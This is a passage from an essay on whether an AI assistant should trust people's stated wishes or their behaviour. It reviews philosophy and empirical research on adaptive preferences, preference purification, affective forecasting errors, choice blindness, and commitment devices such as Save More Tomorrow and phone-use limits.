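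These tests can disagree. Suppose a pianist loses the use of one hand, gradually comes to find the piano dull, and builds a happy life as a composer. Elster's test makes the new preference suspect, because it arose in the same way as the fox's. Nussbaum and Khader would have little reason to object, since the composer lacks nothing basic. Their verdict seems better, and it suggests that the origin of a wish isn't enough to discredit it.

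It is easy to mistake a reasonable choice between bad options for adaptation. A woman who says she wants to stay at home may be responding to a street that isn't safe. Khader stressed that people in such positions often bargain sensibly and haven't lost the ability to judge their own interests. An assistant that overruled her wish and encouraged her to go out could put her in danger. It could instead ask what she would want if the street were safe, or help to make it safer and then ask again. In the case of the radio, it could arrange to borrow a keyboard for a month.

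Even that kind of help can change what people want, though the keyboard is probably harmless because the person can hand it back. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes adaptation from learning because an adapted preference is no better informed than the one it replaced. But a system that refuses to follow any adapted preference needs a way to tell which changes are legitimate, and one that simply satisfies current preferences may shift them in undesirable ways.

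### The rational self behind the behaviour

Economists face the same problem when they use people's choices to measure their welfare. Many treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, an approach the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. This resembles the common idea that the "real" person wants music, and that tiredness and clever software get in the way.

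Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, began with a more cautious rule that never overrules a choice. Roughly, option *x* is better for a person than option *y* if they never choose *y* when *x* is available. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* presents the rule as a way to define welfare directly by choice, without assumptions about hidden objectives that may be impossible to verify. But it gives no recommendation for someone who chooses the phone on six evenings and music on the seventh, since they sometimes choose each when the other is available.

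Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements that discard suspect choices, so that the rule can rank more options. They describe each choice by its options and its "ancillary conditions", such as the time of day, which may affect behaviour but which the analyst treats as irrelevant to welfare. A choice is suspect if these conditions impair the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out what they intend. If tiredness makes all the evening choices suspect, and in the morning the person always books music lessons when that is an option, then music ranks above the phone.

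Under the stated-wish model, every choice is suspect but no wish is. Bernheim and Rangel's refinement would let an analyst discard a wish too, for example if the person expressed it when drunk or after misreading the question. On their approach, the condition a person was in when they made a choice can disqualify it, and the analyst doesn't have to show that what they chose was bad for them. Someone must still decide which conditions count as impairments, for example that tiredness does and morning optimism doesn't.

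In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that purification assumes an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Economists describe the shell in detail but offer no psychology of the agent inside. One defence is that the mind has a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one, and that the reflective system is the inner agent. Infante and colleagues reply that the reflective system probably evolved later, to support the automatic one, so they see no obvious reason to expect it to produce consistent preferences by itself.

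One of their examples is an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Whatever the delivery time, they were more likely to choose something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than just after lunch. The time of day when they chose seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so the choices look inconsistent. But the inconsistency doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake.

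Infante and colleagues then ask what would happen if the distortions disappeared. Joe chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes and feelings, but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake will give and how much good the fruit will do. Suppose that this knowledge doesn't settle which is better overall. He still feels drawn to whichever is more prominent, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he takes it. Even with perfect reasoning, then, his choices might depend on the display as much as Joe's do.

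The person with the phone could be in a similar position. Even with perfect willpower and full information, they might prefer music when they think about their life in the morning and the phone when they sit down in the evening. If so, neither preference reflects who they really are better than the other does.

Thinking longer doesn't necessarily settle such conflicts either. The statistician Leonard Savage once found that his choices between some imaginary gambles broke a rule of his own theory of rational decision. He redescribed the gambles as tickets in a single lottery, reconsidered, and reversed one of his preferences, which felt to him like correcting an error. Infante and colleagues accept that he reached preferences he could live with, but they see no reason to think that his particular series of reflections led to the only correct answer. The same doubt applies to someone who reflects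 for a year on how much music they want.

Defenders of purification can reply that they don't need an inner agent. If someone says they want music, regrets most evenings on the phone and believes that scrolling makes them miserable, we can call the scrolling a mistake because it conflicts with nearly everything else they think. This works when the person's other attitudes agree, but it can't help with SuperReasoner's choice about cake, because his other attitudes leave the question open. In *On the Econ within* (2016), a reply to Hausman, the three critics acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. *Permissible preference purification* (2023) identifies the disputed assumption as the claim that true preferences don't depend on context.

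Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a household that pays more than it has to has made a mistake, because the prices rank the options independently of anyone's judgement. A wish about one's life is mistaken in this sense if it depends on a false belief about a similarly independent fact, such as how much an orchestra pays. Where there is no independent ranking, their argument gives no basis for saying whether the wish or the scrolling is the error.

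They also suggest a more modest use for purified preferences. A doctor treating an unconscious patient may have to resolve inconsistencies in the patient's earlier answers to reach a decision, and can do so without claiming that the patient held the resulting preferences all along. A designer could likewise adopt the stated-wish model as a rule for acting on someone's behalf. The designer would then have to defend the rule by how well people fare under it, or by their right to direct their own lives, because the designer could no longer claim that the wish reveals a hidden rational self.

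### Wishes that people construct, and values they try to learn

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, people construct their preferences from reasons and values rather than consulting a finished list. They evaluate the options in several ways and weigh these evaluations against each other as far as they can before deciding. If asked about music, the person with the phone might consider its beauty, the company of other players and the hours of practice, and then say that they want it.

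On this account, a wish can be mistaken because it doesn't follow from the person's own reasons. Someone who wants music mainly for company, for example, chooses badly by their own standards if they ask for a piano and a soundproof room. An assistant that trusted the wish completely would install the soundproofing, but if it first asked why they wanted music, it might find them a choir.

Sometimes a person's reasons don't settle which life to choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends that a system leave such gaps in place instead of filling them on the person's behalf. If the person then decides to be a musician and says so, they aren't reporting a preference they already had, so the statement can't be a false report. The paper notes that an act of will, such as resolving to follow a certain career, may itself give someone a reason to act. This supports deferring to the wish,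 but it also means that the person could have chosen otherwise without error, and may choose differently next year.

People also often describe their wishes as guesses about values they are still trying to discover. Someone who takes up the violin and finds it tedious may say that they were wrong about what they wanted. They treat their disappointment as evidence of this, but they also look for other explanations.

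Suppose the person with the phone thinks there is an even chance that they value music for itself, and a separate even chance that they enjoy their friends' company. They then spend a happy evening playing in a group. If either cause would be enough to make the evening happy, and nothing else would, the chance that they value music rises to two-thirds. Then they remember that they enjoy every evening with these friends, even when they are only washing up. The company already explains the happy evening, so the chance that they value music falls back to a half, and they would learn more from an evening of playing alone.

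On this view, a stated wish can be mistaken, like any belief, because it can misdescribe the person's values. Like the interim values Dai had in mind, it is only a best guess, so it would be odd to trust it completely.

But people may talk as if they were discovering their values when there is nothing fixed to discover. Someone who lives for music as a teenager and loses interest as an adult may have been right about themselves both times, because their values changed. Or they may have been wrong as a teenager, and cared mostly about being in a band. Their memories and behaviour could fit either explanation. If the adult says "I never really wanted it", the system has to decide whether to treat this as a correction of the old wish or as a new wish that is no evidence of whether the old one was true.

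## Experiments and long-term surveys on whether people know what suits them

When an adult says "I never really wanted it", a system can't be sure that the old wish was wrong. Researchers have the same difficulty when they try to measure how often people are wrong about what suits them. They can call a wish wrong only by comparing it with something else, usually how satisfied the person later says they are, whether they later endorse the wish, or whether they choose differently when asked again. All of these come from the person whose judgement is in question.

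Suppose the person with the phone joins an amateur orchestra and plays in it for five years. They rated their life at 7 out of 10 before joining and rate it at 7 now, so by that measure acting on their wish for music made no difference. They also say that the orchestra is one of the best things in their life, though they might have said the same about a gardening club. And they turn down a chance to leave, perhaps because their friends play in it. More measurements of the same kind won't show which of these three to trust. Someone has to choose, and that choice is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense, just as trusting the wish was. Researchers have to make the same choice in trials that bind people's later conduct and in experiments with recommendation systems, even though both record real decisions.

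Most of the research also tests forecasts of feelings, such as "Music would make me happier", which are narrower than wishes about a life. These forecasts can be wrong under the stated-wish model. But people often want things because they expect to enjoy them, so bad forecasts would be a reason to doubt many wishes.

### Feelings after a loss or a gain

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own feelings an affective forecast. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) compared such forecasts with people's reports of their general happiness on a scale from 1 to 7. In one study, 194 students who had never been through a break-up predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and 36 students whose relationships had recently ended reported how happy they were. Students without a partner made a similar forecast about finding one. In another study, 33 assistant professors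 predicted how happy they would be after getting or not getting tenure, a permanent post, and 67 former assistant professors reported how happy they were. The researchers also questioned voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 Texas governor's election and telephoned them a month later.

| Event | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Break-up within the past two months | 3.89 | 5.42 |
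| Relationship begun within the past six months | 5.79 | 5.91 |
| Tenure refused within the past five years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Tenure granted within the past five years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Preferred candidate lost a month ago | 4.07 | 5.33 |
| Preferred candidate won a month ago | 4.90 | 4.40 |

People expected losses to hurt for longer than they did, but their forecasts about gains were much more accurate. Across the three studies, the average effect size, expressed as a correlation, was about 0.4 for negative events, which is substantial, and between 0.02 and 0.12 for positive events.

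The individual comparisons are weaker than the averages suggest. Only seven of the professors had failed to get tenure within the past five years. The studies of break-ups and tenure also compared different people, and those who would suffer most from a break-up may take the most care to avoid one. The election study followed the same voters, but the researchers reached only 25 of the original 57.

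Gilbert and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call the psychological immune system, the habits by which people play down, reinterpret and excuse what has gone wrong. It works best when people don't notice it, so they leave it out of their forecasts. The election gave some support for this explanation. Supporters of Ann Richards, who lost, rated George Bush's prospects as governor at 2.93 out of 7 as they left the polling station, and expected to give him the same rating if he won. A month after his victory they rated him at 3.60. He had not yet taken office, so his performance as governor could not explain the rise.

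This is a problem for anyone who judges a choice by whether the person later endorses it. If people grow fond of a governor because they are stuck with him, they may grow fond of a life for the same reason. An assistant that ignored someone's wish for a career in music and steered them into accountancy might find them quite content five years later and conclude that the wish had been wrong.

The results cast less doubt on the wishes themselves. Overestimating how long a refusal would hurt doesn't make someone wrong to want tenure. The error matters when the fear of a loss outweighs something else, as when a person stays in an unhappy relationship because they expect to be miserable for years without it. On this evidence, a wish to avoid something deserves more suspicion than a wish to have something. The wish to play music is less suspect, unless it is mainly a fear of never learning to play.

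### Two questions about the same feeling

For over a decade, textbooks and newspapers presented these findings as evidence that people are poor judges of their own future feelings. Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that part of the error came from how researchers asked their questions. In a typical study, researchers ask people to imagine that their candidate has lost and to say how happy they will be "in general". After the election, they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the candidate. People may take the first question to be about how they will feel when they think of the result, in which case their forecast and their later report are about different things.

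To test this, the researchers surveyed 394 students before and after the 2008 presidential election. John McCain's supporters expected to be unhappy if Barack Obama won, at about 3 out of 9. When the researchers later asked some of them how happy they were in general, their forecasts looked too gloomy by 1.44 standard deviations. When they asked others how happy they were about Obama's victory, the error was only 0.05. Obama's supporters overestimated their general happiness by 0.48 but slightly underestimated their happiness about the result.

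The correlation between students' forecasts and their later reports was 0.89 for feelings about the election and 0.30 for feelings in general. The higher figure combines both candidates' supporters, so anyone who knew which candidate each student preferred could have predicted much of the difference in feelings. It shows that students knew whether they would welcome the result, but it is weaker evidence of how well they could distinguish mild pleasure from delight.

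In another experiment, students predicted how happy they would be after an exam. Some first answered two extra questions, about how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. This made it clear that the next question was about their happiness in general. These students did not overestimate how much an expected or better-than-expected grade would affect their happiness, and their overestimate for disappointing grades was two-thirds smaller than the other students'.

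Levine and colleagues also combined 84 earlier studies with 9,870 participants. On average, people overestimated how strongly they would feel by 0.55 standard deviations. The overestimate was 0.80 when researchers asked about feelings in general after a delay, 0.37 when they asked about feelings toward the event itself after a delay, and close to zero when they asked about feelings toward the event immediately.

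Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that the analysis had left out studies that contradicted it, miscoded others, and pooled conditions designed to have opposite effects. They calculated that people overestimated their feelings about an event by about half a standard deviation, whether people reported those feelings immediately or later. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, rejected the recalculation as selective. They also pointed out that each of the disputed groups contained only seven studies, and that delayed questions about general happiness still produced the largest errors. Seven studies are too few to support firm claims about accuracy by either side.

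The reply included a new experiment on how fast a feeling fades. People who read a summary of a newspaper story about a child's death predicted that the full story would make them feel bad, at 4.92 out of 9. Those who read the full story reported 4.33 when asked straight afterwards, 3.41 after answering two questions about how well written and absorbing it was, and 2.93 after watching a neutral video for two minutes. The prediction was nearly right for readers still thinking about the child, but about two points too high for those who had watched the video.

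Both sides agree that people overestimate how much a single event will affect their general happiness. How to judge a wish depends on which of the two feelings the wish was about. If someone wants to play at their sister's wedding, it seems fair to ask how they feel about having played. It would be odd to call the wish a mistake because the wedding made no difference to how cheerful they are on an ordinary day. But if they want music because they are unhappy and think it will cure them, then how they feel on an ordinary day is the right thing to ask about.

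### Forecasts about ordinary days and the next five years

People may know more about their ordinary days than about rare events such as break-ups and elections. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) followed 209 Australian residents for a week. Each evening, participants reported how they had felt that day and predicted, on scales from 0 to 100, how they would feel the next day. Their phones also prompted them nine times a day to report how they felt at that moment.

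People overestimated their positive feelings by only 2 or 3 points. Their forecasts of negative feelings averaged 29.5, the same as their evening reports but well above the 23.7 they reported during the day. A system therefore has to decide whether a bad day is one that feels bad while it is happening or one that the person describes as bad afterwards.

An accurate average is not enough for choosing between options. When participants expected the next day to be 10 points more pleasant than usual for them, it turned out to be about 3 points more pleasant. On average, they were right about the direction but exaggerated the difference. Moeck and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis by Mathieu and Gosling, which similarly concluded that people get the level of their future feelings wrong but do better at predicting who will feel more and who less. The average correlation was 0.28. If forecasts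 and feelings both follow bell curves, this means that, of two people, the one who expects to be happier will be happier about 59% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

Consistent errors can be harmless. Someone who overrates both music and gardening by 2 points will still choose correctly between them, but may choose wrongly if they overrate only the one they happen to be thinking about.

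In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2017) studied predictions over five years, a period closer to that of a life plan. They used a German survey that asked the same people every year how satisfied they were with their lives, from 0 to 10, and how satisfied they expected to be in five years. The data covered 1991 to 2004 and more than 180,000 annual interviews. The questions didn't mention any particular event, so they avoided drawing attention to one in the way that Levine and colleagues criticised.

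In their first interview after losing a husband or wife, people underestimated how satisfied they would be five years later by an average of 0.63 points. People who had just lost a job or become disabled were also too pessimistic, and the newly married were too optimistic. The results for separation and divorce showed no reliable error in either direction.

Some of the widowed may have been wrong about what would happen to them rather than how they would feel. For example, they may not have expected to find a new partner. But those who were still widowed five years later made errors of about the same size, which suggests that people failed to foresee how far they would adapt. Odermatt and Stutzer also consider whether people come to use the scale differently. A widow may rate her life a 7 because she now compares it with the year of the funeral, even though she feels no better than when she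 would have rated it a 6.

These people were forecasting their satisfaction after events that had already happened, not stating wishes. The newly married come closest to a test of wishes, since most of them had presumably wanted to marry. They expected too much satisfaction, which suggests that a system should predict less satisfaction from a fulfilled wish than the person does, though it doesn't show that they would have been better off single.

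Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) concludes that researchers deciding which problems deserve money should use people's reports of how they feel about their lives, not intuitive guesses about what a condition is like. This is sensible for someone comparing chronic pain with other problems from a distance, but it may not be right for a person deciding what to do with their own evenings.

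The literature probably understates how well people predict their feelings. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* reports that two-thirds of the articles in two meta-analyses focused on inaccuracy, with words such as "error" and "bias" in their titles. Yet studies have found that people sometimes overestimate their future feelings, sometimes underestimate them, and sometimes predict them accurately.

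### California and the attention that a question attracts

Asking people about a wish may distort it. For *Does Living in California Make People Happy?* (1998), David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman surveyed nearly 2,000 students in the American Midwest and southern California. Some rated their satisfaction with their own lives, while others estimated how satisfied a student like themselves would be in one of the two regions.

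The students in the two regions were equally satisfied with their lives overall, but both groups expected someone like themselves to be more satisfied in California. Californians did like their weather better, but weather counted for little in how they rated their lives as a whole. It counted for more when students imagined the life of someone in the other region. Schkade and Kahneman called this a focusing illusion, in which people comparing two places attend to the differences and exaggerate how much they matter.

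The study compared different groups of students and did not follow anyone who moved. Californians may also judge their lives against those of other Californians, so the groups could give equal ratings despite a real difference between them. And the students were estimating someone's satisfaction, not saying where they wanted to live. A student may want to live by the sea for its own sake, without expecting to be more satisfied there.

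Even so, the mechanism applies to wishes. "Would you like more music in your life?" makes the listener think about music. If music would occupy a twentieth of an ordinary week but occupies half of the person's attention while they answer, they may give it ten times the weight it will have in that week. A system that trusts the answer completely will exaggerate the importance of whatever it asked about, whether music or gardening.

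Asking people to think through their ordinary days can help them predict what will make them happy. Levine and colleagues describe an experiment in which students predicted their happiness after an important game. Some first filled in a diary of how they would spend the following days, including classes, meals and time with friends. This made their forecasts less extreme but didn't eliminate the error. An assistant could likewise ask the person with the phone to go through a normal Tuesday hour by hour before saying how much music they want in it, though it would then be doing more than accepting the person's first answer.

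### Defending an answer one never gave

Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) studied how people explain an opinion that isn't theirs. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, they gave 160 people a paper survey on moral questions, attached to a clipboard. As each person filled in the later pages, a hidden patch of paper peeled away and reversed the meaning of two statements they had already rated. Someone who had agreed that a practice was wrong now appeared to have agreed that it was acceptable. The researchers then asked people to read out some of their answers and explain them.

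Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversed statements as their own view, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally said. The researchers call this choice blindness. Johansson, Hall and colleagues first showed it in 2005 with photographs of faces. People chose the more attractive of two faces, received the other photograph by sleight of hand, and often gave reasons for preferring it.

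The experiments don't show that stated wishes are arbitrary, because they tested moral opinions rather than wishes about one's own life, and people had formed some of those opinions only as they ticked a box. It would presumably be harder to persuade a woman who had played the violin for twenty years that she had asked for a quiet life without music.

Experiments with false feedback make it less reassuring when someone confirms a wish. If an assistant wrongly records that a person wants to perform in public, and later reads the wish back to them, they may agree and supply reasons. Those reasons may be fluent and sincere but have played no part in what the person previously thought. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg and colleagues found that false feedback could also shift people's political attitudes, and that some of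 the shift remained a week later. If the same happened here, the assistant's recording error would have become a real wish. To detect the error, the assistant would need to ask the person again without showing them the earlier answer.

### Choosing against one's own happiness

Judging people's choices by their later happiness is unfair if they knowingly want something else. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues (2012) investigated this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* They gave about 2,700 people imaginary choices, such as one between a job paying $80,000 that left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that left time for six. The participants included patients in a doctor's waiting room, a telephone sample of American adults, and university students. They said which option they thought would make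 them happier and which they thought they would choose.

The option people expected to make them happier was also the one they said they would choose about 83% of the time. The disagreements were systematic. Expected happiness was the best single predictor of choice, but people's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness also helped explain it.

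Even if everyone's forecasts were perfect, a researcher who judged people's choices by happiness would still count about 17% of the choices as mistakes. Some of the people who chose the option that made them less happy may have done so to pay for their children's education.

The choices were imaginary, and people may describe themselves as more dutiful or more ambitious than they are. The same group later studied a real decision in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), surveying 561 American medical students who had just submitted their ranked choices of hospital training programmes. The rankings put different relative weights on the programmes' features than the students' expected well-being did. Such a choice affects years of a person's life, so this study is much closer to the question of what people want from life than a study of choices about sleep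 and salary. It shows that the students didn't aim only at their own well-being, but it can't show whether that was a mistake.

### Letting people say which one was the mistake

If someone's wishes and behaviour conflict, a researcher could show them the conflict and ask which they want to change. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) did this for choices between lotteries in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They first asked participants, with money at stake, which of several rules they wanted their decisions to follow. One rule was that someone who prefers A to B, and B to C, should prefer A to C. Participants then chose between lotteries and sometimes broke rules they had selected.

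The researchers pointed out each conflict and let participants revise the choice, give up the rule, or leave both as they were. Many of those who had wanted to follow a rule changed their choices to fit it. They gave the general principle more weight than the particular decision, which they treated as a mistake.

Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing the assumption behind the stated-wish model. Wanting music but spending the evening on the phone is roughly like endorsing a rule but choosing a lottery ticket that breaks it. The result is some evidence that people want others to correct their conduct to fit their principles. It also shows that economists aren't imposing these standards on people who don't care about them, at least in the case of participants who paid to have the rules applied or who revised their choices to fit them.

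But the analogy is loose. Accepting an abstract rule of consistency takes little effort, whereas acting on a wish for music takes up evenings, and someone may drop the wish when they see that. Telling participants that two of their answers conflict also suggests that they should change one, and a choice between lotteries is easier to give up than a principle that sounds rational. Infante and colleagues' doubt about Savage's revised choices applies here too.

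A researcher could use the same design on wishes by showing people their stated wish for music beside a record of their evenings and letting them revise either the wish or their evening plans. To avoid favouring the wish, half of the participants could see the record first, with an explanation of what they seemed to get from those evenings. If people changed the wish as often as their plans, the stated-wish model would look much less natural.

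### Getting what one said one wanted

Long-term surveys can follow people who state a life goal and then reach it. *The Path Taken*, by Christopher Niemiec, Richard Ryan and Edward Deci (2009), surveyed 147 people one year after they left college and again twelve months later. Participants rated how important various aspirations were and how far they had attained them. The researchers classed personal growth, close relationships, community involvement and health as intrinsic aspirations, and money, fame and an attractive image as extrinsic ones.

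People who valued an aspiration tended to make progress towards it, whether it was intrinsic or extrinsic. Better psychological health was associated with progress on intrinsic aspirations but not on extrinsic ones. Progress on extrinsic aspirations was associated with more signs of ill-being.

The aspirations in this study are much closer to stated wishes than forecasts of feelings are. If the result is right, people who wanted wealth or fame and got closer to them gained nothing in well-being, which counts against trusting such wishes completely. But nobody assigned the aspirations at random, so someone may pursue money because they are already anxious, and would be more anxious without it. Participants also rated their own progress and health, so a person in a good mood might report closer friendships and fewer headaches. Finally, the study covered twelve months early in working life,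 when ambition may be most tiring and have brought the fewest rewards.

A later meta-analysis by Emma Bradshaw and colleagues (2023) gives broader support to part of the finding. It combined 105 studies with about 70,000 participants and found that people who put extrinsic goals ahead of intrinsic ones reported lower well-being, though the correlation was modest (−0.22). This result concerns how much people value their goals, not what happens when they reach them, so it can't show whether they wanted the wrong things or failed to get what they wanted.

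Carol Nickerson, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues could make that distinction for money in *Zeroing in on the Dark Side of the American Dream* (2003). They used data on some 12,000 people who entered selective American colleges in 1976 and rated how important it was to be very well off financially. Nearly twenty years later, the same people reported their household income and life satisfaction.

Those who had cared more about money as students were less satisfied on average, but the difference shrank as household income rose. Much of the harm therefore seemed to fall on people who had wanted to be rich and weren't. An assistant that could help people earn more might do better by helping them do so than by talking them out of wanting money.

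Family life was the exception. The more people had wanted financial success, the less satisfied they were with their families, whatever their income. A person might think the trade-off worthwhile, or might not have known they were making it. In the second case the wish was mistaken by their own standards, but the survey doesn't show which case is more common. It also can't show that ambition caused the dissatisfaction, because people who expect less from family life may put more of their hopes into work.

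The two studies of attainment have different findings about money partly because Niemiec and colleagues measured changes in psychological health over one year, whereas Nickerson and colleagues measured satisfaction in early middle age. Someone's first years in a law firm could make them ill, and they could still be glad of the career at 37.

### Whether a wish will last

A wish that suits a person now may not suit them in ten years. In *The End of History Illusion*, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013) asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 either how much their personality, values and preferences had changed over the past ten years or how much they expected them to change over the next ten. The researchers then compared the predictions of, for example, 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years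 younger predicted.

In another experiment, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band play in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier play that week. Of the study's results, this is about the closest to the case of the person with the phone, who may be planning a life around a taste that won't last.

One objection is that people exaggerate how much they have changed because they like to think they have improved. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality against a separate survey that had measured the same people twice, about ten years apart. The changes it recorded were close to those that people remembered and larger than those they predicted. The researchers had no such check for values and preferences, so the objection is stronger there.

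Another objection is that people may predict no change as their best guess even when they expect to change. Suppose a person rates the importance of music at 5 out of 7, and is equally likely to rate it at 3 or at 7 in ten years. Their best single guess is 5, so they predict no change, but their rating is certain to move by 2 points. A study that compares the size of predicted changes with the size of actual ones will count this person as suffering from an illusion, though they have made no mistake. The researchers also asked people directly how much they expected to change, and the objection applies less well to those questions.

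People's major life goals seem fairly stable, at least when researchers compare people with each other. Brent Roberts, Megan O'Donnell and Richard Robins (2004) asked 298 students to rate the importance of their life goals six times over four years at college. Students who cared more than their classmates about a goal at the start generally still did at the end, although the average importance of most goals fell. Olivia Atherton and colleagues (2021) followed 251 people from about 18 to about 40 and also found that life goals were moderately to highly stable.

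A person's first priority can change even when this kind of stability is perfect. If every student rated music 2 points lower at 40 than at 18 and rated family exactly the same, the students who cared most about music at 18 would still care most about it at 40, and the two sets of music ratings would correlate perfectly. But anyone who had rated music 1 point above family would now rate it 1 point below. A system that builds someone's life around a wish needs information about how that person ranks their goals, which a high correlation across a group doesn't provide.

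A stable wish can still be mistaken, because it may rest on the same false belief for twenty years. Stability mainly helps with planning, since it suggests that someone who asks for music at 20 will probably still want it at 40.

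## Field trials and clinical practice in which a past wish governs conduct

Employers, banks and hospitals sometimes let a person's earlier stated wishes override their later behaviour. For example, an employee can sign a form in January that will raise their pension contributions in June, and a patient can refuse a ventilator years before they might need one. These arrangements come close to applying the stated-wish model, and researchers have followed some of the people who used them.

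### Saving for retirement

Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2002), in *Defined Contribution Pensions*, compared what employees said about saving with their employer's records of what they did. In January 2001 they sent an online survey to 590 employees of a large American food company and received 195 usable answers. On average, respondents thought they should be saving 13.9% of their income for retirement. About two-thirds said they were saving too little, and only one said too much. Respondents seemed to be aware of how much they were saving, since those who said they saved too little were putting 5.8% of their pay into the company's retirement plan, compared with 9.0% for those who thought their rate was about right.

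Of every 100 respondents, 68 said they saved too little, 24 of those 68 planned to raise their contributions in the next few months, and 3 of those 24 did so within four months. The last figure is imprecise because it is based on about 46 people who planned an increase, of whom six or seven made one. But even if the true rate were three times as high, most of those who planned to raise their contributions would not have done so.

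Other evidence in the same study makes it doubtful that these employees really preferred to spend the money, as their behaviour might suggest. At three companies where new employees had to sign up for the retirement plan, between 26% and 43% had joined after six months. When the companies began to enrol new employees automatically, leaving them free to opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan after six months. Most of them also kept the contribution rate and the investments their employer had picked, which few people had chosen for themselves under the old rules. New recruits are unlikely to have suddenly become so much keener on saving. Many people seem to have done whatever took no effort, so their inaction is very weak evidence of how much they wanted to save.

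This supports trusting the stated wish, but mainly by weakening the case for trusting the behaviour. Choi and colleagues admit that they don't know what people meant when they said they saved too little or intended to save more. People may say they ought to save more in the way they say they ought to floss, without wanting anyone to hold them to it.

Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed a plan that uses the same inertia to carry out the wish. Under the plan, described in *Save More Tomorrow* (2004), employees commit part of their future pay rises to retirement saving. Their contributions then go up automatically with each rise unless they leave the plan. At the first company to try it, 78% of those offered the plan joined, and 80% of those who joined were still in it after their fourth pay rise. Their average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% over 40 months. That is close to the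 13.9% that employees of the food company named as their ideal, though the two groups worked at different firms.

Employees were not randomly assigned to the plan, so those who joined may have been readier to save than those who didn't. Still, the automatic step seems to matter. Choi and colleagues report that their own intervention, which omitted it, was unsuccessful.

Save More Tomorrow worked very well by the standard of people's stated wish to save more. It is harder to tell whether they were glad of it. Staying in the plan is weak evidence of approval, because automatic enrolment shows that many people will stay in almost any plan when staying takes no effort. An employee with expensive debts might have done better to pay them off first. Someone who trusts the wish to save because inaction isn't evidence of what people want can't also treat their failure to leave the plan over 40 months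 as proof that the wish was right.

### Locked accounts and limits on phones

Commitment devices provide a more direct test, because people ask for a restriction on their own later choices. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 randomly chosen clients an account that barred withdrawals until they reached a date or balance they had set themselves. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was its main attraction. The bank allowed early withdrawals only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. Of the 710 clients, 202 accepted, nearly half of them to save for a celebration such as Christmas or a birthday.

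After a year, average savings among everyone offered the lock, including those who refused it, had grown by 411 pesos more than in a control group. This was only about $8, but it equalled about 81% of what they had held before. The estimate is not very precise. The bank had also visited a third group to encourage them to save in their existing accounts. The average difference between that group and those offered the lock could be due to chance, but the offer did make people more likely than those in the third group to increase their savings by at least a fifth.

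Clients' choices when the lock came off are more direct evidence of whether the wish was right. Within the year, 110 accounts with a goal date matured, and in 109 of them the client chose to leave the money in for another term. That is only weak support for the earlier wish if there was little to withdraw, and many of these clients may have had almost nothing in their accounts. Ashraf and colleagues found that half of all the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, or about $2. Of the 62 people who had locked their money until it reached a certain amount, only six reached that amount.

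People who lock up their savings may want protection from others rather than from themselves. A woman may do so because her husband or cousins keep asking for the money. Her spending before she had the account then reflected their wishes as well as hers, and an observer who attributes it to weak willpower has misunderstood both why she spent the money and why she wanted the account.

The best evidence on phone use comes from *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some received an app that let them set daily time limits for their other apps. Nobody paid them to set limits. Changes took effect only the next day, so a person who wanted to scroll on Tuesday night could not raise Tuesday's limit. Most people set limits strict enough to affect their use. Over twelve weeks, access to the limits reduced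 use of social media, web browsers and YouTube by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

People were therefore using their phones more than they wanted to, judging by what they chose a day in advance. The experiment also showed that behaviour depends on earlier behaviour. A separate group was paid $2.50 for each hour they cut from their daily use over three weeks. They cut it by nearly an hour a day, and for the three weeks after the payments stopped they still used these apps about 19 minutes a day less than other people. If a past payment can change how much someone scrolls now, the time they spend scrolling isn't a clean measure of how much they like it.

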